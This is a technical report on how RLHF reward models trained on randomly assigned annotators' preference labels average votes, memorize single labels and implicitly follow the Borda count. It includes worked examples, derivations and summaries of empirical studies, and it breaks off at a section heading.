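# Reward models trained on randomly assigned annotators: why the votes average out and what remains of the lottery

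## What are random labeling, reward models and voting lotteries?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model to people's preferences. A model that has only learned to predict text reproduces the patterns in its training data, including harmful ones. Developers cannot describe in full what a good answer looks like, but people are much better at recognizing a good answer than at defining one. Developers therefore show people pairs of responses, record which one they prefer, fit a scoring function to these choices, and train the language model further to make high-scoring responses more likely. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls RLHF the dominant technique for aligning language models with human goals and values.

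The people who make the comparisons (labelers, or annotators) do not always agree. They judge under instructions, in a cultural context and often in a hurry, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that two reasonable annotators may differ over the same pair. A single scoring function must still produce one set of scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when annotators disagree, fitting this function is a way of aggregating preferences as well as a statistical estimation problem. It therefore falls under social choice theory, the mathematical study of combining many people's preferences into one decision.

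Usually only one person labels each pair, so there is no vote on it. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models. To limit costs, they had only one contractor label each comparison in most cases. If chance decides which person receives which pair, the procedure is much like choosing by lot. In this report, random labeling means that each comparison goes to a person drawn at random from a population, who answers by their own preference. Only the choice of person is random, so once we know who received the pair, we know the label.

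### One comparison, followed through

Suppose a prompt asks for a view on a contested public question and has three possible responses. Response A takes a side, B sets out the arguments, and C declines to answer. In a population of 100 people, 45 rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst, 35 rank them C, B, A, and 20 rank them B, C, A. The vote share of one response over another is the fraction of the population that prefers the first to the second.

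| Comparison | People who prefer the first response | Vote share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | the 45 | 45% |
| A over C | the 45 | 45% |
| B over C | the 45 and the 20 | 65% |

A has the most first places but loses both of its pairwise votes, while B wins both of its votes despite being the favorite of only 20 people. These 100 people are more divided than the InstructGPT labelers were. Two people drawn at random from the example agree about A and B only 50.5% of the time, and about B and C 54.5% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues measured about 73% agreement among the labelers who produced their training data, the rate expected if the pool split roughly 84 to 16 on every pair.

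Suppose a developer's software picks A and B as the pair to compare and sends them to one of the 100 people, drawn at random. This person prefers A with probability 45%. A's vote share, the fraction of the population that prefers it, is therefore also the probability that a randomly drawn labeler prefers it. Much of what follows relies on this equality.

If the draw falls on one of the 45, the dataset gains a record with the prompt, A as the preferred response and B as the rejected one. As Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank*, a binary choice conveys the direction of a preference but not its strength, so a labeler who finds B intolerable and one who barely prefers A leave the same record. In the formal model that Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) present in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, the training algorithm also has no information about who the annotators are.

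The developer next fits a reward model, a function r that gives each response to a prompt one score. Developers can build it from a language model by removing the final layer and training what is left to output a single number. To connect scores with comparisons they need an assumption, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, on which the probability that one response beats another is the logistic function of their score difference:

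P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 0.2 gives about 55%, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%. Only differences matter, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Training picks the scores that make the recorded answers as probable as possible. Equivalently, each record contributes a loss of −log P(preferred beats rejected), and the developer minimizes the total. Our one record for A over B pushes A's score up and B's down, and the push is stronger if the current scores made that answer less probable. If the draw had picked one of the 55 people who prefer B, the push would have gone the opposite way.

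What the developer finally wants is a policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Fine-tuning starts from a base policy, π₀, and looks for a new one with a high expected reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the base. The penalty is 1/β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. If training finds the exact optimum, the result has a simple form, which Halpern and colleagues give in their survey:

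π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(β · r(y)) / Z

Here y is a response, β is the tilt strength, and Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(β · r(y)) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. The tilt multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, so a small difference in reward can cause a large difference in behavior. If A and B start out equally likely and B's reward is higher by 0.2, a tilt strength of 10 gives B 88% of their combined probability, and a tilt strength of 30 gives it 99.8%.

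(Authors do not agree on what to call β. Ouyang and colleagues write it for the weight of the penalty, which is the inverse of the tilt strength. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, write it for how closely a person's choices follow their utilities, a quantity that appears here as η, the choice precision.)

### Deciding by lot

A voting rule is a function from the voters' preferences to an outcome. A deterministic rule picks one of the alternatives, while a randomized rule produces a lottery, a probability distribution over the alternatives from which the organizers draw the winner. Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, explains that theorists study lotteries because they offer a way around a limit on deterministic rules. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if there are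 three or more alternatives and no voter can gain by lying, then under any deterministic rule either one fixed voter always gets their way or some alternatives can never win.

The best-known way around the problem is random dictatorship, in which the organizers draw one voter at random and adopt that voter's favorite. In the example, A wins with probability 45%, C with 35% and B with 20%. No voter has a reason to lie, because a voter's report matters only if they are drawn, and then an honest report elects their favorite. A 1977 result of Gibbard's implies that, among rules that treat all voters equally and always elect a unanimous favorite, only random dictatorship is immune to manipulation in expected utility. The drawback, as Lederer stresses, is indecision. The outcome depends on chance whenever two voters have different favorites, and if 99 of the 100 people put B first, the hundredth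 person's favorite would still win one time in a hundred.

One can apply the rule literally to language models. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a naive version in which developers would fit a separate model to each individual and pick one of these models at random at deployment. Preference datasets work very differently. A labeler in RLHF sees two responses and chooses one, and never names a favorite among all possible responses.

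The voting rule for this smaller task is the random-labeler protocol, which answers a question with two options by drawing a labeler at random and following their choice. *Random Dictators with a Random Referee* (Fain, Goel and colleagues, 2018) studies a closely related mechanism that draws three voters, takes the favorites of two, and lets the third, the referee, make the final choice between those favorites. This last step is a random-labeler protocol.

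With two options, the protocol is the same as random dictatorship, because choosing from a pair means naming one's favorite in it. If a developer showed A and B to one random labeler and shipped whichever response that person chose, users would get A, the minority's choice, with probability 45% and B with probability 55%. This fully meets the definition of a lottery, whereas majority rule would give B for certain. Each of the 100 people has the same 1% chance of being the one who decides, and arguments for the ex-ante fairness of such rules (their fairness before the draw) can build on this. Theorists have also proved bounds on the distortion of random dictatorship and related rules, which is how much welfare they can lose in the worst case. A model trained on randomly assigned labels may not inherit these properties.

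### Four places where chance can enter

Talk of "randomness" in RLHF easily runs together several different draws.

*Who labels.* Random labeling concerns this draw, the only one of the four that selects a person. How representative the draw is depends on the pool. Ouyang and colleagues selected their contractors with a screening test, and they write that the group is clearly not representative of everyone who will use the models or be affected by them. A random draw from such a pool gives each contractor an equal chance of selection but excludes everyone else. On Coyne's account, whether that is a fault depends on the labelers' role. If they merely extend the designers' judgment to new cases, as he reads the InstructGPT procedure, designers should pick people who judge as they do. If the labelers have authority of their own as representatives of the population, random or representative selection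 becomes essential.

The InstructGPT procedure departs from the clean model in another way. Each labeler ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and the developers turned each ranking into the 6 to 36 comparisons it implies. All the comparisons from one ranking came from the same person, so the effective number of independent draws was much smaller than the number of comparisons.

*Which pair appears.* The two responses in a comparison have to be selected before anyone can choose between them. In an example from Procaccia and colleagues, the developer first samples two responses at random and then samples an annotator, so the two draws are separate. The selection of pairs doesn't express anyone's preference, but it can affect the fitted scores, because how often a response wins depends on which responses it is compared with. The Borda score also depends on the competitors, since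 it is the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers the response to a randomly drawn competitor. If language models write the candidates, the pairs reflect what those models tend to produce.

Two training runs on identical labels can produce somewhat different models, for instance because they process the examples in a different order. Developers then keep one, but they rarely choose it at random. Ouyang and colleagues chose their final supervised model, the starting point for the later stages, by the score a reward model gave it on validation data. Any luck that remains in the outcome is unrelated to the vote shares.

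Randomness can enter when the deployed model samples a response. A policy is a probability distribution over responses, and the software ordinarily draws one when a user sends a prompt. In the example, the model might return B most of the time and A now and then. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to randomize at this stage. It proposes training several reward functions, chosen so that the share of them that score one response above another matches that response's share of the votes, and fine-tuning a policy on each. One option for deployment is to sample one of these policies for each request, in proportion to its weight, and return its output.

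The draws also happen at different times. The random draws of labelers and pairs, and those in the training run, are made before release, so every user gets the same model. Responses are sampled again for each request, so a user who asks twice may see A first and B second even though the labelers' answers haven't changed. A lottery over people's preferences and a lottery over a model's outputs could in principle have the same probabilities, but this would have to be shown.

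People can also be inconsistent, picking the response they like less by mistake or on a whim. Gölz and colleagues include this noise in their model of each user, but the 100 people in the running example always follow their own rankings.

In RLHF, unlike the random-labeler protocol, no single answer is final. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, describe how the task differs from an ordinary election. Voting theory usually assumes a fixed list of alternatives and full information about each voter's view of them. In RLHF, each labeler sees a small part of an unlimited space of responses, and the developer needs a function that can score responses nobody has judged. The label for A over B is one record among many thousands, some of them from people who would have answered the other way. One reward model has to fit them all, and Gölz and colleagues describe it as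 the utility function of a "mythical user" who best explains the whole collection. If the developer sends the choice between A and B to one random person, the result is a lottery of 45 to 55. If the developer sends it to thousands of random people, one at a time, and trains a model on their answers, does the model reproduce that lottery?

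## Why do randomly assigned labels average out in training?

Chance decides each label, but it has less influence on the reward model's scores as labels accumulate. With many labels on A and B, training settles on one score gap between them, whose size reflects the vote share. A second developer who drew different labelers from the same population would end up with nearly the same gap.

### The gap that fits a divided population

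Let p be the vote share of one response over another, g its lead in score, and q = 1 / (1 + exp(−g)) the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to a label in its favor. A randomly drawn labeler prefers this response with probability p, and the record then adds −ln q to the loss. With probability 1 − p the labeler prefers the other response, and the record adds −ln(1 − q). The expected loss per label is therefore

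L(q) = −p · ln q − (1 − p) · ln(1 − q)

Its derivative with respect to q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is negative when q is below p, zero when q equals p, and positive above that. So the expected loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals the vote share. The score lead that produces this probability is

g = ln(p / (1 − p))

A vote share of 60% gives a lead of 0.405, a share of 90% gives 2.20, and an even split gives zero. In the running example, 55 of the 100 people prefer B to A, so B's lead over A should be 0.201 if A and B are the only responses.

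Training does not back the larger side as strongly as possible, because the logarithm in the loss heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong. On a 60–40 pair, the average loss per label is 0.673 for a prediction of 60%, 0.693 for 50%, and 0.984 for 90%. The loss at 90% is high because four labels in ten contradict the prediction, and each of those has a loss of 2.30. The scores reflect the vote share only because the loss depends on how confident each prediction is. If developers minimized the number of wrong predictions instead, any positive lead for the larger side would do equally well, since the error rate would be 40% whatever the size of the lead.

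In their survey, Halpern and colleagues write the loss for a whole set of responses in the same form, with the population's vote shares in place of individual labels. With three or more responses, one set of scores usually cannot match every vote share, so the fitted scores are a compromise among them.

### What a single label does to the scores

Developers reach the minimum in many small steps, each using a few labels. The label y is 1 if the labeler preferred the first response and 0 otherwise. The derivative of that record's loss with respect to the score lead is q − y. Its average over a random draw of the labeler is q − p, the derivative of the expected loss for the whole population. Each label therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the population's gradient. An estimate from one label is very noisy, but the errors average to zero and cancel over many steps.

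Suppose the first response has a vote share of 60% and the two scores start out equal. A label for the first response raises its lead by 0.5 (times the step size), and a label for the second lowers it by 0.5. Since 60% of the labels favor the first response, the average push is 0.1 upwards. Once the lead reaches 0.405, a label for the first response raises it by only 0.4, while a label for the second lowers it by 0.6. Sixty pushes of 0.4 balance forty pushes of 0.6, so the lead stays where it is on average.

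The same argument applies to a neural network. The gradient for the network's parameters is q − y multiplied by a term that describes how the parameters affect the score lead. This term does not depend on the label, so the label enters the gradient linearly, and the average of the gradients is the gradient for the average label.

Two conditions have to hold. First, people must be assigned to pairs independently of their opinions. If people choose what to judge, the labels average out to the vote share among those who chose that pair. This is a limitation of public datasets. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) uses two of them, PRISM and Community Alignment, in which people mostly judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves.

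Second, the label has to be new to the model. On the first pass through the data, the scores that determine q do not depend on the label y that comes next. By the second pass, training on y has already moved the scores towards it. The gradient then points towards the best fit to the labels in the dataset, which can differ substantially from the best fit to the population.

### How quickly the lottery fades

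If n people have judged the same pair and k of them preferred the first response, their labels add up to a loss of −k · ln q − (n − k) · ln(1 − q), where q is the model's predicted probability that the first response is preferred. This loss is smallest at q = k/n, regardless of who cast which vote or in what order. Luck affects the result only through the difference between k/n, the share in the sample, and p, the share in the population.

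Suppose that 40% of the population prefer one response, and that this response gets the higher score whenever it wins most of the n random labels. With one label, it gets the higher score with probability 0.40, as under the random-labeler protocol. The probability falls to about 0.25 with 11 labels and about 0.02 with 101. The table also gives this probability for a 45% minority, such as the people in the running example who prefer A to B, and the approximate standard error of the fitted score gap on a 60–40 pair.

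| Labels on the pair | 40% minority prevails | 45% minority prevails | Standard error of the gap (60–40 pair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | no finite gap |
| 11 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| 101 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | below 0.0001 | below 0.001 | 0.06 |

Averaging out chance takes more labels when annotators are more evenly split. The number needed to settle a pair grows with the inverse square of its distance from an even split. A 40% minority's chance of winning the vote falls to 2% after about 100 labels, while a 49% minority's takes about 10,000 labels to fall that far.

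Even with enough labels to make the order of the scores reliable, the gap between them still depends partly on luck. With 101 labels on a 60–40 pair, the true gap is 0.405 and a typical error is 0.20, about half its size. Fine-tuning magnifies this error. At a tilt strength of 10, a shift of 0.20 in reward turns even odds into 88%, as in the earlier example. Two developers with 101 labels each would probably agree on which response is better, but could still release models that behave quite differently.

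### More people or more comparisons?

Gölz and colleagues prove a finite-sample bound for many responses at once. In their model, n people come independently from the population and each answers d comparisons. The two responses in a comparison are independent draws from a fixed distribution μ, under which the rarest response has probability μ_min. A response's Borda score in the sample is the fraction of its comparisons that it wins, while its score in the population takes the competitors from μ and counts a comparison with itself as half a win. Their Lemma 11 bounds the distance between the two scores. With probability at least 1 − δ, this distance is, for all m responses simultaneously, at most of the order of

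√( ln(m/δ) / (n · min{1, d · μ_min²}) ) + m · ln(m/δ) / (n · μ_min)

For large n the first term dominates, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of people halves the error. Additional comparisons from the same people help only until d reaches 1/μ_min², which is nine comparisons per person when there are three equally likely responses. Gölz and colleagues make no assumption about how one person's answers are related, and someone who sees the same pair twice may repeat their first answer.

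This distinction matters for real datasets, which usually have far more comparisons than people. The version of PRISM that Verhoeven and colleagues use contains about 57,900 preference pairs from 1,400 people, or roughly 41 each. Their English-language subset of Community Alignment has 137,000 pairs from 770 people, or roughly 178 each. Even if the 40 or so InstructGPT labelers had been drawn at random from the public, a 60% vote share on a pair that all of them had judged would have a standard error of about eight percentage points, and collecting more labels from the same 40 people would not reduce it.

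The proof depends on random assignment. Gölz and colleagues begin with a single pair and let k_i be the number of times person i receives it, and p_i that person's answer (1 or 0). The measured vote share differs from the true share p by the sum of k_i · (p_i − p), divided by the sum of the k_i. Because the draw of pairs is independent of the draw of people, each term in the numerator is zero on average. They then use standard inequalities to show that the numerator is rarely far from zero and the denominator is rarely small. For the Borda score, they apply similar bounds to a response's wins and appearances.

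The bound is weak as a practical guarantee. The lemma leaves the constant unspecified and applies only if δ is at least 2m · exp(−n · d · μ_min / 8). With three equally likely responses, one comparison per person and δ set to 5%, that requires at least 115 people for a single prompt. With 1,000 equally likely responses, n must be well over a million before the first term falls below one, which is the most a Borda score can be wrong by. The lemma shows that the votes average out and how the error scales, but it guarantees nothing about a prompt that only one or two people have judged. Gölz and colleagues analyze one prompt at a time and deliberately set aside what a model might infer from similar prompts.

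### When each pair has one label

Most preference datasets have only one label per comparison. To imitate typical RLHF data, Kaufmann and colleagues took MultiPref, a dataset with four labels per comparison, and kept one of the four at random. With a single label, the sample share k/n is either 0 or 1. If the model can score this pair independently of everything else, no finite gap between the two scores minimizes the loss, and every further training step widens the gap. The response the labeler preferred gets a large lead, and all the model's users receive scores that rest on one person's vote. In the running example, A would come out ahead of B with probability 45%, because the result depends on one randomly drawn labeler instead of an average over many.

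Averaging can still happen across prompts. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts about different public questions, each with one response that takes a side and one that sets out the arguments. One randomly chosen person labels each pair, and for every pair, 45% of the population prefer the response that takes a side. If the model has only a single adjustable score for "takes a side", the 1,000 labels act as 1,000 votes on that score, and the fitted gap will be close to −0.201. A model with a separate score for each prompt can instead fit each vote individually, including the 450 or so for the minority's choice.

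Pooling of this kind erases differences between prompts. If on half of the prompts 80% of annotators prefer the response that takes a side, and on the other half 30% do, the single score will fit a vote share of 55%, which is wrong for every prompt. The model then learns the average vote share over whatever pairs it treats as alike, a grouping that nobody chose.

The theorem on Bradley-Terry training in the survey by Halpern and colleagues avoids the difficulty by assuming that the vote shares are known and that each response can have its own free score. Free scores cause no trouble when the vote shares are known, but when each pair has only one vote, they allow the model to memorize those votes.

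Large networks are flexible enough that memorization is a problem in practice. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on its language model, describes reward models that memorized so heavily that performance collapsed on a second pass over the same data. The developers trained for a single pass on about 4 million lower-quality examples, then on about 350,000 better ones. They also replaced many all-or-nothing labels with intermediate values. Even their most trusted comparisons had a target of 0.999, which corresponds to a score gap of 6.9, so training does not push the gap wider indefinitely. Ouyang and colleagues had earlier run into a related problem with InstructGPT. When they shuffled all the comparisons from their rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass because each response appeared in several comparisons.

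Verhoeven and colleagues measured memorization of each pair by training a reward model with about one billion parameters on 25 different subsets of each dataset, with every pair included in 20 runs and left out of 5. They took the average probability that the models gave to the recorded answer when the pair was in the training data and subtracted the average when it was not. Accuracy on held-out pairs was best after one pass, at 65% for PRISM and 72% for Community Alignment, and fell to 63% and 69% after three. They continued five runs for ten passes, and the training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new pass, which they interpret as a sign that the models had memorized all the examples.

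Verhoeven and colleagues then asked which pairs the models memorized most. The best predictor was the margin of preference. In PRISM, this is the difference between one person's ratings of the two responses. In Community Alignment, the researchers estimated it from how people who saw the same prompt divided. The larger the margin, the more probability the models gave to the recorded answer after training on it, but the margin had much less effect on held-out pairs. The researchers call this a misallocation because they think an ideal reward model would memorize the difficult and controversial comparisons and use general rules for the obvious ones.

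For vote shares the opposite is true. Memorizing the label on a nearly unanimous pair changes little, because almost any annotator would have given the same one, but on a divided pair it makes the model treat one person's opinion as a consensus. The pattern is therefore mildly reassuring. A further analysis of PRISM points in the same direction. Pairs with middling probabilities both in and out of training often involved responses that take a position on politically charged topics, where averaging would produce such probabilities. The evidence is tentative, though. PRISM's training objective encouraged wider gaps where people felt strongly, which may account for part of the margin effect, and Community Alignment showed no comparably clear division by topic.

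Less reassuringly, Community Alignment found that models predicted the choices of people with at most a secondary education much worse when those people were absent from the training data. Almost all of them had joined in a second recruitment wave, and the researchers found no difference in their English proficiency or choice of topics that would explain the result. The models seem to have partly memorized these people's votes as individual cases instead of learning general rules from them.

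A version of the model with three billion parameters memorized slightly more and led to the same conclusions. In both versions, Verhoeven and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, about 2% of the total in the smaller one. Earlier work they review found that this method leads to less memorization than training the full network, so their measurements may understate the problem for developers who train the full network.

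Under random labeling, a vote for the minority's response correctly records what somebody wants. Much of the literature, however, describes the danger as noise. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), for instance, warns that reward models trained on noisy preferences tend to memorize erroneous patterns. A method that removes labels because they disagree with the rest would also remove the minority votes that keep the score gap down to its proper size.

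### Do reward models learn vote shares?

The direct test is to check whether the score gap is smaller on pairs where annotators disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran this test on two datasets in *Diverging Preferences*. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, who could also declare a tie or a slight preference. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, who scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Annotators disagreed about the better response on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases in which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference.

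They also read samples of the contested pairs to find out why people disagreed. More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. Errors in the responses contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Most of the split votes therefore look like real differences in preference, which is the assumption behind random labeling.

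For each dataset, they trained Bradley-Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct in two ways. The first used a single majority label per pair, which changes the voting rule as well as the data. The second used every annotator's label as a separate training example, so a pair with a 3–1 split appeared three times with one label and once with the other. The derivation above applies to the second version, because training on all four labels has the same expected gradient as training on one of them chosen at random, with less variance.

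The test used 500 held-out pairs from each dataset and measured the probability that a model gave to the response it scored higher.

| Training data | Mean probability, agreed preferences | Mean probability, agreed ties | Agreement with individual labels | AUROC for contested pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, majority labels | 0.79 | 0.66 | 66.3% | 0.458 |
| MultiPref, all labels | 0.67 | 0.58 | 64.8% | 0.438 |
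| HelpSteer2, majority labels | 0.75 | 0.67 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| HelpSteer2, all labels | 0.72 | 0.63 | 67.8% | 0.489 |

Zhang and colleagues report that the gaps on contested pairs resembled those on pairs where people agreed, even for models trained on every label. The last column gives the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen uncontested one. Guessing gives 0.5, and all four models fell slightly below it. The test counted as contested only pairs on which annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions, perhaps 55 to 75 of the 500, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. But the results show no sign that the models had learned which pairs people disagree on.

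Training on every vote did, however, seem to bring the model's general level of confidence near the right value. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels gave its preferred response a probability of 0.79 on agreed pairs, while individual annotators chose that response only 66% of the time overall. With all labels, the probability on agreed pairs fell to 0.67, close to the 65% of individual labels that matched the model's preference. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different sets of pairs. But the model's confidence did not vary with how annotators actually split. Its probabilities were too high on contested pairs and, at 0.67, probably too low on pairs where no annotator had rejected the majority's choice. A model would behave this way if it had pooled votes across a broad class of pairs and learned the average.

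Small panels make the test harder. If 80% of a population prefer one response, four random people will be unanimous only 41% of the time, and if 60% prefer it, they will be unanimous 16% of the time. A panel's split is therefore an unreliable guide to the population's, and even a perfect model of vote shares would misclassify some pairs. But small panels cannot be the whole explanation, because other models did better on the same data. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models that output a mean and a variance for each response. These reached AUROCs of 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and a model that predicted the whole distribution of helpfulness scores reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. The mean-and-variance models predicted individual preferences about as well as the ordinary ones. The text of a prompt and its responses evidently contains some information about whether people will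 disagree, and standard training on single scores did not capture it.

These results all concern pairs that the models had not seen. They are consistent with the two-option derivation, which describes the best fit to a pair with many labels, but they show that this fit does not transfer reliably to new pairs. This matters because a policy keeps producing new responses during training.

Later work has often trained on the vote fractions. Halpern and colleagues do this for the ensembles in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards*, and *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) converts the annotators' votes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 into fractional labels. This doesn't change the target for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The loss is linear in the label, so an example labeled 0.75 has the same gradient as the average of four votes split 3–1.

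Data preparation can change the vote share that the model learns, though. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* discards pairs with an even vote. If four people each pick one of two responses and the true vote share for one response is 60%, its average share in the panels that remain is about 65%. A model fitted to those panels would overstate the majority's lead.

*Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that few datasets allow this kind of test, because most publishers release only combined labels. It also points to a complication in MultiPref, where each pair has two labels from crowdworkers and two from screened experts. The two groups disagree substantially on individual pairs, so the vote share that a model could learn from MultiPref is that of an artificial population, half crowdworkers and half experts.

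## Which voting rule does the fitted reward follow?

With unlimited data and a free score for each response, a Bradley-Terry reward model reconciles three or more vote shares by an old voting rule, the Borda count, and ranks the responses by their Borda scores. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that this happens even when designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

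### The Borda theorem

Suppose the developer draws the two responses in each comparison independently from a distribution μ. Write P(y ≻ z) for the vote share of response y over response z. The Borda score of y is its average vote share against a competitor drawn from μ:

Borda(y) = Σ_z μ(z) · P(y ≻ z)

If the draw pairs a response with itself, it counts as half a win.

The proof starts from the gradient for a single pair, which is again the predicted probability minus the vote share, or σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z), where σ is the logistic function. Raising r(y) raises y's lead over all its competitors at once, so the derivative of the whole loss with respect to r(y) adds up these differences:

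∂L/∂r(y) = μ(y) · Σ_z μ(z) · [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)]

At the minimum this derivative is zero for every response that appears in the data. The average win rate that the model predicts for y must then equal its actual average win rate:

Σ_z μ(z) · σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Borda(y)

Every response is compared with the same list of competitors, so the left-hand side depends on y only through the score r(y), and we can write it as f(r(y)). Each term in the sum grows as r(y) grows, so f is strictly increasing. One response therefore has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. This holds even if people's choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model.

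If all responses are equally likely to appear, the ranking matches that of the classic Borda count, in which each voter gives two points to the best of three options, one to the next and none to the last. In the running example, B gets 120 points (two from each of the 20 people who put it first and one from each of the other 80), while A and C get 90 each. The totals are the same even though no labeler fills in such a ballot, because the answers average to the vote shares.

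### From Zermelo to hidden context

Jean-Charles de Borda proposed his count in the 18th century. Its link to fitted scores comes from an equation that sets predicted win rates equal to actual ones, which Halpern and colleagues trace to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry found it again in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957, and Henry Daniels and Thomas Jech later restated it. All of them assumed that the true win probabilities came from a Bradley-Terry model. A 2009 paper by Lowell Anderson and colleagues came closest to the general statement above.

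Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, brought the result to RLHF. They define hidden context as any information that affects people's feedback but is not an input to the reward model, such as the day of the week, the instructions a labeler received, a passing error of judgment, or the labeler's identity. In their model, a hidden variable z is drawn at random for each comparison, and the training data reveal only the average answer over all values of z. If z stands for the person, this average is the vote share, and their setting is random labeling. A divided population and a single person who keeps changing their mind can produce the same averages, so the reward model cannot reflect the difference between them.

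Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that when responses are equally likely, a response's Borda score is its average percentile across people's individual rankings. How strongly a person prefers one response to the next one in their ranking therefore has no effect. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from mostly high-income students, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The assistant learns to leave the grant out, although the information matters far more to the minority who need it than the inconvenience does to everyone else.

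The theorem was tested on synthetic data in which the options are numbers between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 is worth its own number. An option of 0.8 or more is worth either twice its number or nothing, with equal probability, depending on a hidden variable. On average, the options of 0.8 or more are worth the most, but their Borda scores lie between 0.45 and 0.55, near the middle of the range. The learned scores closely followed the Borda scores and departed from the average values.

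If a response wins every vote against all the others, no finite score fits best. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on large scores. Procaccia and colleagues show that a response's actual win rate then equals its predicted win rate plus a term proportional to its score. This sum rises with the score, so the scores still rank responses in Borda order if all responses are equally likely to appear.

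### Why one score cannot hold every vote share

Suppose A, B and C in the running example are equally likely to appear. Their Borda scores are 0.467, 0.567 and 0.467, so A and C must have equal fitted scores. We can set both to zero and call B's score g. A's predicted win rates against itself, B and C must add up to its actual total of 1.40, which gives 0.5 + σ(−g) + 0.5 = 1.40. So σ(−g) = 0.40 and g = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405.

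| Comparison | Vote share | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 45% | 40% |
| A over C | 45% | 50% |
| B over C | 65% | 60% |

Every prediction is wrong by five percentage points, and the errors cancel out for each response. The model gives A and C the same reward, although 55 of the 100 people prefer C to A. B's lead over A is also twice the 0.201 it would be without C, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

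More labels would not help, because no set of scores can produce the gaps ln(p / (1 − p)) that the running example requires. Score gaps around a loop from A to B to C and back to A always add up to zero, a condition given in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026). The required gaps are −0.201, 0.619 and 0.201, which add up to 0.619.

In Dong and colleagues' example, two thirds of people prefer the first response to the second, two thirds the second to the third, and two thirds the third to the first. This majority cycle makes the conflict obvious, but the running example fails the condition even without a cycle. Unless the population happens to follow the Bradley-Terry model, a fitted reward would match three vote shares exactly only by coincidence.

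Dong and colleagues split the excess loss of a reward model into two parts. The first comes from features too coarse to tell some responses apart, and the second from conflicts between vote shares that no scores can reconcile. In experiments on joke ratings, sushi rankings and chatbot comparisons, finer features reduced the first part and increased the second, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A model could give the added detail no weight, so finer features cannot worsen the best possible fit, and the intermediate optimum probably reflects limits of training. Finer features do not remove the conflicts between vote shares and may reveal more of them.

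### Borda is not majority rule

The most popular response can lose even if a majority puts it first. Suppose 60% of people rank the responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins both its pairwise votes by 60 to 40, so almost any form of majority rule would choose it. But if all three responses are equally likely to appear, B has a Borda score of 0.633 and A only 0.567, because 40% of people rank A last and nobody ranks B last.

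B's fitted score is about 0.31 above A's, and C's is about 1.24 below A's. The model therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, but only 40% do. B scores higher than A because everyone prefers B to C. Each response has only one score, so the unanimous preference for B over C also raises B in the comparison with A.

Halpern and colleagues describe this tendency as favoring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. Borda's defenders value it for finding compromises and holding back polarizing options, while critics object that it rewards blandness. Borda can depart from the majority only so far, though. A response that wins all its pairwise votes may not rank first, but it always scores above average, because its Borda score is above one half and the average over all responses, weighted by how often they appear, is exactly one half.

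Borda's rule also gives people a reason to lie, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. In the 60–40 example, members of the majority can help A by claiming to prefer C whenever they compare B and C. If they all do so, B's average falls to 0.433, C's rises to 0.5, and A wins with its average unchanged at 0.567. Under the random-labeler protocol, this lie would not help them, because an answer about B and C could only decide between those two, and lying would get them the response they like less.

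### The choice of pairs is part of the rule

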